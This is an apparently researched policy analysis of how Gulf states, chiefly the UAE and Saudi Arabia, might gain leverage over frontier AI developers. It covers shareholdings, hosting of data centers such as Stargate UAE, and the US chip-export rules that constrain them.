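G42 ran into this problem at Cerebras, a Californian company that designs AI chips. G42 agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, which would have given it more than 5% of the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras may postpone IPO as US government investigates potential AI tech transfer*. When Cerebras applied to list on the stock exchange in September 2024, G42 was also its largest customer, providing more than 80% of its revenue.

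The two companies had voluntarily notified CFIUS of the purchase. They then changed the deal so that G42 would get non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS had no authority over the sale of such shares, NBC Miami reported. Cerebras was still waiting for the review to end in March 2025, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025).

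Giving up votes may have been the wrong concession. The rule for minority stakes depends on access to technology, board rights and involvement in decisions, and non-voting shares can come with all three. CFIUS also had a reason to be suspicious of G42 that had little to do with votes. G42 had worked closely with the Chinese company Huawei, and officials feared that American chip technology might reach China through G42. AGBI reported that G42 had already been required to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the US to get Microsoft's investment in G42 cleared.

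On 31 March 2025, about six months after applying to list, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Renaissance Capital (2025) reported that Cerebras dropped the plan in October 2025, just after raising $1.1 billion privately, so the review wasn't the only reason for the delay. Cerebras listed in May 2026.

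G42 was therefore able to invest, but without voting rights, and Cerebras had to explain its relationship with G42 to the government when it most wanted to list quickly. A frontier developer's lawyers would consider this case if a Gulf fund asked for an observer seat.

G42 probably had more influence at Cerebras as a customer than it could have had as a shareholder. In a filing before its listing, Cerebras (2026) disclosed that a significant majority of its 2025 revenue still came from customers based in the UAE. A company can't easily refuse a buyer that provides so much of its revenue, whether or not the buyer owns shares. No frontier developer is known to depend nearly as much on Gulf customers.

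### Anthropic's change of mind on Gulf money

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi money on national-security grounds, according to CNBC and a later article in The American Bazaar, published in 2025. The money would have bought shares from FTX, which had acquired about 8% of Anthropic in 2021 and was selling the stake to repay its customers. FTX's estate sold most of the shares in March 2024 for a reported $884 million.

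The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. It bought about $500 million of the shares, according to filings in the FTX bankruptcy case. These shares reportedly had no voting rights. Anthropic had evidently objected to Saudi Arabia, not to every state investor from the Gulf. Anthropic also owed Abu Dhabi no favor for the purchase, because the money went to FTX's creditors.

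A year later, on 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic staff in a Slack message that the company would itself seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained and published the message. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei admitted that the investment would "enrich dictators" and wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, according to Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*.

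Amodei proposed to limit Gulf investors' influence by accepting only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would give them no say in what Anthropic did. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because that would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments.

Even with a narrow contract, he wrote in the text that WIRED published, the implicit promise of investing in future rounds could give Gulf investors some "soft power" and make their requests a little harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to other things. He planned to see how much it could raise without agreeing to them, probably many billions, and then "hold firm" if the investors asked for them.

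Heads of frontier developers rarely say in writing that an investor could influence their company without any legal right to do so. This one did, in a memo to his own staff, where he had no need to flatter an investor. Still, he was describing a risk, not something that had happened. The requests he had in mind were also for things like data centers, and nothing in the memo suggests he expected anyone to ask for more careful testing.

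QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round soon afterwards, in September 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, and MGX co-led the round of February 2026. Neither investor has disclosed any special rights. Anthropic may have refused to grant any, it may have granted some in a private side letter, or the investors may never have asked.

Soft power only makes a difference when the investor wants something that the company wouldn't do anyway. According to thezvi, Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. If MGX had asked for the evaluators, Anthropic could have agreed without changing its plans. Asking Anthropic to slow down alone would have tested MGX's influence, and the prospect of a few billion dollars would probably not have persuaded Anthropic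 to agree.

### Does soft power survive a listing?

Gulf shareholders have lost most of this leverage over Anthropic. The implicit promise that Amodei described was valuable because a private company has to find a fairly small number of investors who can each invest a very large sum. Anthropic no longer has to, so the company wouldn't worry much if a Gulf fund hinted that it might skip the next share sale.

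Private investors' special rights, such as rights to information and to appoint directors, also usually lapse when a company goes public. US securities rules then limit what the company can tell one shareholder without telling the others. Anthropic could still give MGX private information under a confidentiality agreement, but MGX couldn't legally trade on it. If Anthropic told MGX about a serious safety failure before telling the market, MGX would have to hold its shares until the news came out, even if it expected them to fall. A fund that wants to be able to sell might therefore prefer not to receive private information.

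A shareholder can threaten to sell instead. If MGX quickly sold a stake worth about $20 billion, it could push down Anthropic's share price, which would hurt employees who receive shares as pay. But Anthropic wouldn't lose cash, and MGX would get a worse price for its shares. The threat might be more effective if MGX said it was selling because of a safety failure and other investors took that as a warning. MGX could carry out the threat only once, because it would then no longer be a shareholder.

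Some private bargaining is still possible. Anthropic sold some of its shares privately in November, and a public company that needs money in a bad market can still negotiate terms with one large buyer. Gulf funds could regain some of their soft power in a downturn if they still had money to invest when others didn't. The UAE funds still have their soft power at OpenAI, which hasn't listed yet.

MGX's outside investors may also limit what it can demand, because a manager ordinarily has a duty to run a fund in its clients' interests. Nobody has published the terms of MGX's fund, so it may have more or less freedom than most managers. It could defend a safety condition on financial grounds by pointing out that a disaster would wipe out the stake. It would find it harder to justify lower returns for its clients to make other people safer. Abu Dhabi could avoid this limit by making the demand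 through a fund that invests only the state's money, or by writing the aim into the terms of MGX's next fund before investors commit.

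## How much leverage does hosting data centers give?

Hosting has given the Gulf states little leverage over frontier developers so far, because the developers run little of their computing there and could move most of it. A host would have more leverage if the planned sites opened and computing stayed scarce. Even then, it could more easily influence whether a developer expands in the Gulf than how the developer behaves once there.

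### What is running in the UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate. The rest of the campus is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

It isn't clear whether even the first 200 megawatts are running. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC reported that the structures were up and that electrical and mechanical work was well under way (Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A month later,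 officials promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026), though most other accounts still give 200.

The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers with satellite images and company disclosures. On 23 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site as under construction with no computing capacity yet, and projected 200 megawatts for 1 December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. But the latest image of the site was a year old, and Epoch AI based the December date partly on the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. The first buildings may have opened or been delayed until 2027.

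OpenAI may not have been legally committed to the site either. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The UAE had expected OpenAI to take 20% of the campus, which is the entire first gigawatt.

OpenAI runs models on GPUs inside the UAE, and Abu Dhabi officials use them to check permit applications against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. OpenAI calls this its local inference service and the size of the service isn't public.

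There is no public evidence that any frontier developer trains its main models in the Gulf. Officials and companies mostly describe using the data centers for inference. The ambassador spoke of serving about half the world's population from Abu Dhabi, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, spoke of connecting every UAE government agency to the most advanced models. But a finished Stargate UAE could be used for training. Epoch AI expects it to have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100 chips, which the industry uses as a unit of measurement.

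### Saudi Arabia's projects

Saudi Arabia had about 467 megawatts of data centers in early 2026. Humain alone wants 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, as EnterpriseAM reported, then 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. To meet its 2027 target, Humain would have to reach over three and a half times the whole kingdom's early 2026 capacity within about a year.

The projects it has announced are smaller or less certain. The xAI agreement in the table comes from Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*, and the Nebius agreement from Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. The construction details come from two 2026 MEED articles, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, and the chip orders from The National.

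| Project | Size | Status in autumn 2026 | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI site | 500 MW or more | Framework agreement of November 2025 | xAI |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW, in a planned campus of 1.5 GW | Under construction; first capacity due in late 2027 | Nebius, up to 50 MW (preliminary) |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Humain was looking for a builder | None named |
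| Nvidia chips, first part | 14 MW, about 6,000 GPUs | Installation due to start in late 2026 | Humain's own cloud |
| Nvidia chips, second part | 70 MW, about 21,000 GPUs | Planned from mid-2027; contracts not final | An unnamed US client (50 MW) and Humain's cloud |

The sizes can't be added together, because some of the chips may go into the buildings listed above them. Nebius is a Dutch cloud company that rents computing power to others, so it isn't a frontier developer. The unnamed American client could be one, but 50 megawatts is enough for only about 15,000 of these chips.

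### How much could a host switch off?

The entire Middle East had roughly a gigawatt of data center capacity in 2026, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Colossus 2, a single xAI site in the United States, draws about 946 megawatts.

A Gulf host can switch off the share of a developer's computing capacity that it controls. For OpenAI, that capacity is currently the local inference service plus whatever is running at Stargate UAE. If the first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE are live and OpenAI uses all of them, they make up 10% of its capacity assuming it has 2 gigawatts running worldwide, or 5% assuming it has 4 gigawatts. If the 200 megawatts aren't live, the share is probably close to zero.

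Finishing Stargate UAE wouldn't necessarily raise the UAE's share of OpenAI's computing, because OpenAI is also expanding elsewhere. Galileo Research (2026) attributes 15.3 gigawatts to OpenAI, apparently including unbuilt sites. Stargate UAE's one gigawatt would be 6.5% of that. The estimate is weak, but OpenAI has seven Stargate sites in the United States alone (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*), so the UAE is unlikely to supply most of its computing.

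xAI could come to depend more on a Gulf host. A 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia would make up 35% of the combined capacity of that site and Colossus 2. The true share would be lower, since xAI has other computers and will probably have more by the time anyone finishes the Saudi site. Anthropic isn't a named customer of any of these Gulf projects.

A developer that lost 7% of its computing would probably lose less than 7% of the value it gets from computing, because it would cut back free use and less urgent experiments to keep serving paying customers and doing its most important research. But if OpenAI were training its next flagship model at Stargate UAE, the host could delay that model even if it controlled only a small share of the company's capacity. The host couldn't easily destroy the work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the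 latest copy on other chips.

### Why developers want Gulf power

OpenAI's regional policy lead told the UAE's state news agency that the company's talks with the country began in 2023 with the question of where to find enough chips and energy (WAM, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). In the United States, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, according to The National, and a new AI campus can wait years for one. Some campuses also face local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of OpenAI's sites is under construction, has banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI.

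The UAE doesn't have gigawatts of spare power. It used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including about 3 for data centers. Running at its full one gigawatt all year, Stargate UAE would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, almost three times as much as all the country's data centers do now. The 5-gigawatt campus would use a quarter as much as the whole country.

The UAE can build quickly because state-backed companies plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together. Two of them are spending $6.1 billion on a project that combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027. A $980 million gas plant at Al Dhafra will add another gigawatt, for data centers.

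Low electricity prices matter less than speed. Cheap electricity reportedly helped attract xAI to Saudi Arabia, according to RCR Wireless' *Elon Musk's xAI eyes data center expansion in Saudi Arabia*. If power in the Gulf cost three cents less per kilowatt-hour than in the United States, a 1-gigawatt site would save about $260 million a year. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, or $7.6 billion a year if everything lasts five years. The saving is about 3.5% of that annual cost, and an expensive delay or a higher insurance bill could easily cancel it out.

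Speed gives a host leverage only while the developer can't get power as quickly elsewhere. A developer that needs a gigawatt next year may accept conditions it would refuse if it could wait until 2029, when American sites now under construction should be open.

### Who controls each part of a site

The host doesn't control every layer of a data center. The contracts for Stargate UAE aren't public, so the following table relies on what is known about ownership and on the powers any government has over property in its territory.

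| Layer | Who controls it at Stargate UAE | What the host could do | How the developer could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Abu Dhabi | Refuse permits or further expansion | Expand in another country |
| Power | State-backed utilities | Cut or ration the supply | Use backup power for a while and move the work |
| Building | G42 | Lock out staff or end a lease | Go to arbitration and move the work |
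| Chips | Probably G42, under US export rules | Keep the machines and rent them to someone else | Ask Washington to stop further shipments |
| Cloud software | Mostly American companies | Disconnect the machines | Lock the host out of the system |
| Model weights | OpenAI | Try to copy them from machines it holds | Encrypt them, delete them remotely or keep the best models elsewhere |

A host has the most control over the physical layers, where it can do little except stop everything at once. If Abu Dhabi cut the power to Stargate UAE, its own officials might lose the AI systems they use. The shutdown would also hurt G42, which Epoch AI thinks probably owns the chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $4 million a day, which G42 would be spending on idle equipment. OpenAI would lose some computing capacity, but depending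 on the lease, it might be able to stop paying.

A host that seized the machines wouldn't get OpenAI's models if OpenAI deleted the weights first. The host could still run one of the many models whose weights are free to download, or rent the chips to another company if US rules allowed it. But it would soon need replacement parts and newer chips, which American companies supply.

The model weights are the most sensitive part of the site. Whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Jesse Marks, who heads a research and advisory firm, called this the "panopticon effect" in an interview with EnterpriseAM. He was talking about governments that store their data abroad, but a developer faces the same problem. Encryption makes copying the weights much harder, but a state that holds the machines has time and skilled people to attempt it. A host could try to gain leverage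 by threatening to copy the weights, but copying them is exactly what a security condition is meant to prevent.

Refusing to let a developer expand is a more practical threat. The host breaks no contract, leaves no chips idle, and loses only the future business. The threat works only on a developer that wants to expand there.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described a pattern in foreign investment that became known as the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company builds a mine abroad, it can choose among several countries, so each has to offer good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it. The government can then raise taxes or demand a share, and the company will tolerate a lot before abandoning its investment. The original bargain becomes obsolete because bargaining power has shifted to the host country.

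Gulf states have taken over foreign-owned assets before. American oil companies owned Aramco until the Saudi government took a 25% stake in the 1970s, and it reached full ownership by 1980. The companies couldn't move the oil fields, and by then Saudi Arabia could find other people to help run them.

If data centers worked the same way, a Gulf state could attract developers with easy terms now and ask for safety conditions later. There are three problems with this.

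Much of the sunk money belongs to the host. If G42 owns the building and the chips at Stargate UAE, it can't take its investment elsewhere and needs a tenant to pay for it. OpenAI, like a mining company that rents its mine, would have less of its own money tied up in the site. A developer would have more to lose at a site where it owned the chips or had promised to pay for capacity whether or not it used it.

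Chips also lose value much faster than oil fields. If they lose a fifth of their original value each year, a host that seized chips three years after they were bought for $10 billion would get $4 billion worth. Humain is due to start installing Nvidia's current generation of chips in late 2026 and the next generation about half a year later. Without new chips, a site soon becomes a poor place to run frontier models, although its substations and power lines will last for decades. A host therefore has to keep the developer, the chip supplier and the US government reasonably happy.

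The third problem is that developers can move their work elsewhere. Inference can often switch to another site within hours if the model is already running there and chips are available. Spare chips may be hard to find when the whole industry is short of computing, so hosts have the most leverage then. Developers may also back out during construction. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas.

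Vernon's pattern fits local business better. Stanciuc reported that in November OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, agreed to work together for five years to supply OpenAI's models to Emirati companies, schools and public bodies. OpenAI can't move those customers elsewhere, and it will find them harder to give up as it invests more in serving them. But it could lose at most its UAE business, which is probably worth much less than releasing a major model on time.

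For Stargate UAE, the best time for the UAE to ask for a safety condition is before OpenAI signs a lease, while OpenAI can still accept or reject the whole package. The UAE would also need OpenAI at that point, because a campus without its best-known tenant would be harder to sell to others. Later, each replacement of the chips would give both sides another chance to renegotiate. The host's power would rise and fall with the scarcity of computing, rather than grow steadily as it would with a mine.

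### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, as Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks by striking Gulf states that host American forces. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage.

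AWS divides each region into zones of one or more data centers so that customers can keep running when one zone fails. A second zone in Bahrain went down in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it couldn't recover customer data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup arrangements could withstand, in a notice quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

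The outages disrupted some banks, but most customers had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent, because AWS had advised it from the first days. This episode is the closest thing to a test of what would happen if a Gulf host switched off a large site. Customers who had prepared moved their work within weeks or months, and the worst hit were those with no copies elsewhere, who lost their data for good. A frontier developer can afford to keep copies of its weights in several countries and has had an obvious reason to do so since March, and each copy weakens the host's threat to cut the power.

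Moving a large AI workload would still be harder than moving a bank's database, because the workload needs tens of thousands of scarce chips. AWS could offer its customers space in its own data centers around the world, but an AI developer might not have such space.

The war has also made the UAE's main project more expensive. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The first gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt campus will probably stay where it is, with extra protection. The UAE is likely to spread the rest over several locations and is considering air defenses and underground halls, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

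Every additional site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Splitting the campus also makes it less suitable for large training runs. If the UAE follows this plan, its data centers will be harder for an enemy to disable, but most of them will be better suited to inference than to training, and hosting inference gives the host less influence.

Developers and their suppliers haven't given up on the region. Nvidia and Nebius announced their agreements with Humain in October, shortly after a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November to sign four agreements. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees no reason for the war to stop construction and points out that Ukraine has kept building under fire. But the Nebius agreement is preliminary, most of the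 Nvidia order isn't final, and OpenAI's November agreements mainly concern the use of its models. Putting $38 billion of equipment in a war zone is a much bigger decision than signing a preliminary agreement, and a developer that has alternatives can ask the host to bear more of the risk.

### Anthropic's objection to training clusters

Dario Amodei's objection to large training clusters in the Gulf was political and predated the war. In the 2025 memo to his staff, he warned that authoritarian governments could use their part of the supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that governments could in principle seize data centers on their territory and use the AI inside them. He considered this a smaller danger than China, which develops its own frontier models, because a country that only hosts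 data centers can run advanced models but can't push the technology forward.

The UAE's ambassador argues that his country has committed itself to American technology and isn't hedging. If he is right, the UAE has a strong reason not to seize anything, because that would end its access to American chips. But this doesn't fully answer Amodei's worry about what a government could do if its interests changed.

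His argument also applies to a host that wants safer AI. To stop an unsafe training run, Abu Dhabi would need the physical ability to interrupt it. If Anthropic gave it that ability, Abu Dhabi could also use it to demand military help or a copy of the model. A developer that takes this risk seriously will keep its most important training in its own country, no matter how the host promises to use its influence.

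## How do US chip-export rules limit Gulf influence?

The US government decides which companies in the Gulf can buy advanced AI chips, so a Gulf host that pressured an American developer would risk its own chip supply. The UAE has won much better access since 2024. Over the same period, G42 broke with Huawei, and the UAE promised huge investments in the United States and fought alongside it against Iran. The published rules now in force don't cover how developers test or release their models. A Gulf state could probably add a safety condition that Washington liked or didn't care about, but it would have trouble keeping one that Washington opposed.

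### How a chip license works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology that could have military uses. A company may need a BIS license to export advanced GPUs, or servers built around them, depending on the country, the buyer and the purpose, according to the law firm Covington's guide to the rules, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

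The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, including Group A:5 for close US partners and Group D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A seller needs a license to supply chips to a Chinese company's branch, even in a friendly country. It may also need one for any customer if it knows that the chips will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or help make weapons of mass destruction.

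The export rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by making its chips in Taiwan. The rules still apply after delivery, so a Gulf company may also need a license to send its chips to another country or transfer them to another company in its own country.

BIS can attach conditions to a license and revoke it later. Gulf shareholders have no such power over money they have already paid.

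### G42's break with Huawei

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to keep the chips from China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) expanded the controls, and sellers then needed licenses to export the chips to the UAE as well. The UAE was in Group D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and the expanded controls covered the whole group.

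CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the Biden administration's support for Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42. But the administration set strict security terms, and G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. G42 gave up Huawei and its equipment, and got $1.5 billion from Microsoft and a way to obtain American chips.

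Washington's condition that G42 remove Huawei equipment is the clearest case in the Gulf of one side using its support to change how an AI company behaves. Washington had what it needed to enforce the condition. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale, because Chinese makers were short of both volume and quality. BIS could refuse a license with little loss to the United States while other buyers were waiting for the same chips. Inspectors could easily check whether a server hall contained Huawei machines. Washington also cared more about China than about G42's business.

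Washington imposed the condition on the Gulf, and G42 had no other source of comparable chips. Abu Dhabi would have much less leverage if it asked OpenAI for better testing, because OpenAI has other sites and investors. The condition covered only part of Abu Dhabi's holdings. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Mubadala and another Abu Dhabi fund, ADIA, still invest in China.

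### The diffusion rule and the deals of 2025

According to CEPA, the Microsoft deal inspired the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom were exempt, while countries such as China and Russia faced the harshest restrictions. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier with about 150 others, including Israel and Switzerland. The Gulf governments were furious, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble*.

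The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. It was meant to give the best American models and large clusters of chips to countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. These mitigations mainly covered protecting chips and weights from theft and misuse, not how a developer tested its own models.

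The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. It then announced large chip deals during the president's tour of the Gulf, though many of the terms were still undisclosed, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. The UAE signed a framework with the administration that month, promising "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Abu Dhabi was therefore paying for access to chips partly by helping to build data centers in the United States, where it has no control over land or electricity.

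In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first large chip purchases by Gulf companies, allowing G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At two kilowatts per chip, each company's chips would draw about 70 megawatts, or about 140 if the department was counting Nvidia's two-GPU modules. Both figures are below the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, so G42 would have reached its license limit before it ran out of electricity, although American companies could apply for their own licenses.

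Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Middle East Institute, which has urged the department to publish them. The American Security Project wants the department to clarify the requirements, and doubts that BIS has enough staff to do its job. BIS lost $20 million of its budget in 2025 and laid people off, and the reporting requirements will achieve little if it lacks the staff to review the reports.

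### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security improved the UAE's status with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It removed the country from the groups for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Group A:5. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE can now more easily get chips, as well as some military equipment and commercial satellites.

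The UAE's exit from Group D:4 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips sold to almost any buyer there. BIS kept the requirement but exempted sales in which the company receiving the chips and everyone who will use them are on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

The table shows where Gulf buyers stood in late 2026. The entry for other UAE companies reflects a further rule BIS issued in November, which Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes.

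| Buyer | Does the seller need a license? | How long the arrangement lasts |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the military | No | No end date |
| G42 and Core42 | No | Until 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, in the UAE | No | No end date |
| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No end date |
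| Other UAE companies | Yes, but BIS presumes that it will approve | No end date |
| Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Yes | BIS can revoke the license |

The exemption for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned companies, so a Mubadala subsidiary can't use it. MGX is mentioned only in a sentence about BIS's intentions in the rule's preamble, which gives it no right to buy chips. Anthropic isn't on the list, but it or any other company operating in the UAE can ask to join. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that listed companies also have fewer mandatory filings to make to CFIUS.

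The rule strengthened American companies in the UAE as well as their hosts. Before July, Microsoft and OpenAI needed licenses for their planned data centers there, and getting them could take months. Now OpenAI can bring in its own chips under an exemption with no end date. G42's exemption does have an end date, and if G42 lost it in April, it might have to rely on OpenAI, its tenant, to fill the building with chips. This gives G42 a reason not to quarrel with OpenAI in the meantime.

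### Would G42 become American?

The condition that G42 and Core42 become US companies appears in BIS's explanation of the rule but not in the legal text. According to the explanation, if they haven't become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. Under a note in the legal text, the authorization expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice. On a strict reading, G42 could become a US company and still need BIS to act before the deadline.

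It isn't clear whether G42 could satisfy the clause by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority of its shares. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to unnamed people cited in *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

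Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring G42. She thinks the ambiguity will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". Washington also benefits from the ambiguity, because it could trade a renewal for something else it wants from the UAE.

A sale would hurt one of G42's main businesses. G42 offers governments and important industries "sovereign AI", meaning computing that stays under their own legal and political control. American courts can order American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer.

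American majority ownership of G42 would also change who could use Stargate UAE as leverage. Sheikh Tahnoon would no longer control both G42 and MGX, and the new owners could refuse to risk losing a profitable tenant to support an Emirati policy. Abu Dhabi would still control the land, permits and power, but it would lose its influence over the terms of the lease.

### Saudi Arabia's weaker position

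Saudi Arabia started on the same terms as the UAE in November 2025 but didn't get the UAE's July upgrade. Washington can revoke Saudi Arabia's license for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that the license "may be ephemeral". The exemptions for American companies apply only in the UAE, so xAI's planned site in Saudi Arabia would need licensed chips, even though xAI can import chips freely into Abu Dhabi.

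Park attributes the difference partly to defense ties. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India shares. BIS also has an officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling. Park doesn't know whether Humain has a similar arrangement, and thinks that without one, Washington may find Saudi compliance harder to judge. She puts less weight on the UAE having signed its framework six months before Saudi Arabia signed an AI agreement.

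The UAE's status is more secure than a license, but perhaps only slightly. BIS issued the July rule without public comment, and it took effect the day BIS announced it. A later administration could reverse it the same way. The main obstacle would be political, since American companies will by then have spent billions of dollars on the assumption that chips can reach Abu Dhabi.

### What the rules require

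The rules mostly concern who gets computing power and whether it reaches China. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended them from physical chips to remote access in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A seller now needs a license to supply any data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China or another embargoed country. The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, far below the computing power of about two million H100s that Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have.

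A data center has to tell its chip supplier enough about its customers to show that it's below the limit. If it won't, the supplier has to assume that a license is required. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that government lawyers had once concluded the Commerce Department lacked the authority to license computing power overseas. Washington now claims that authority. The rule also applies to G42 and the American companies on the UAE list.

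None of these requirements would make OpenAI test a model for dangerous abilities, report an accident or delay a release. The July rule has no such term, and the published summaries of the November rule don't mention one. Export rules regulate the sale and use of the chips, so Washington learns much more from them about a data center's customers than about how those customers develop AI.

Security is a partial exception, because the unpublished requirements for G42 and Humain may include protecting model weights from theft. If they do, Washington already imposes a kind of safety condition, but it applies to the Gulf hosts. The Diffusion Rule went further by controlling exports of the weights themselves. BIS never enforced that control and removed it in November, along with a program for approving trusted data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

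### What the UAE offers Washington

The UAE can also offer investment that the United States wants. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there, about 28 times the size of MGX's first fund and more than three times Mubadala's portfolio. Abu Dhabi would need a long time and many funds to spend that much, and some of the investments would surely have happened anyway. Still, a pledge this large gives the UAE investments it can speed up or slow down when a chip decision is due.

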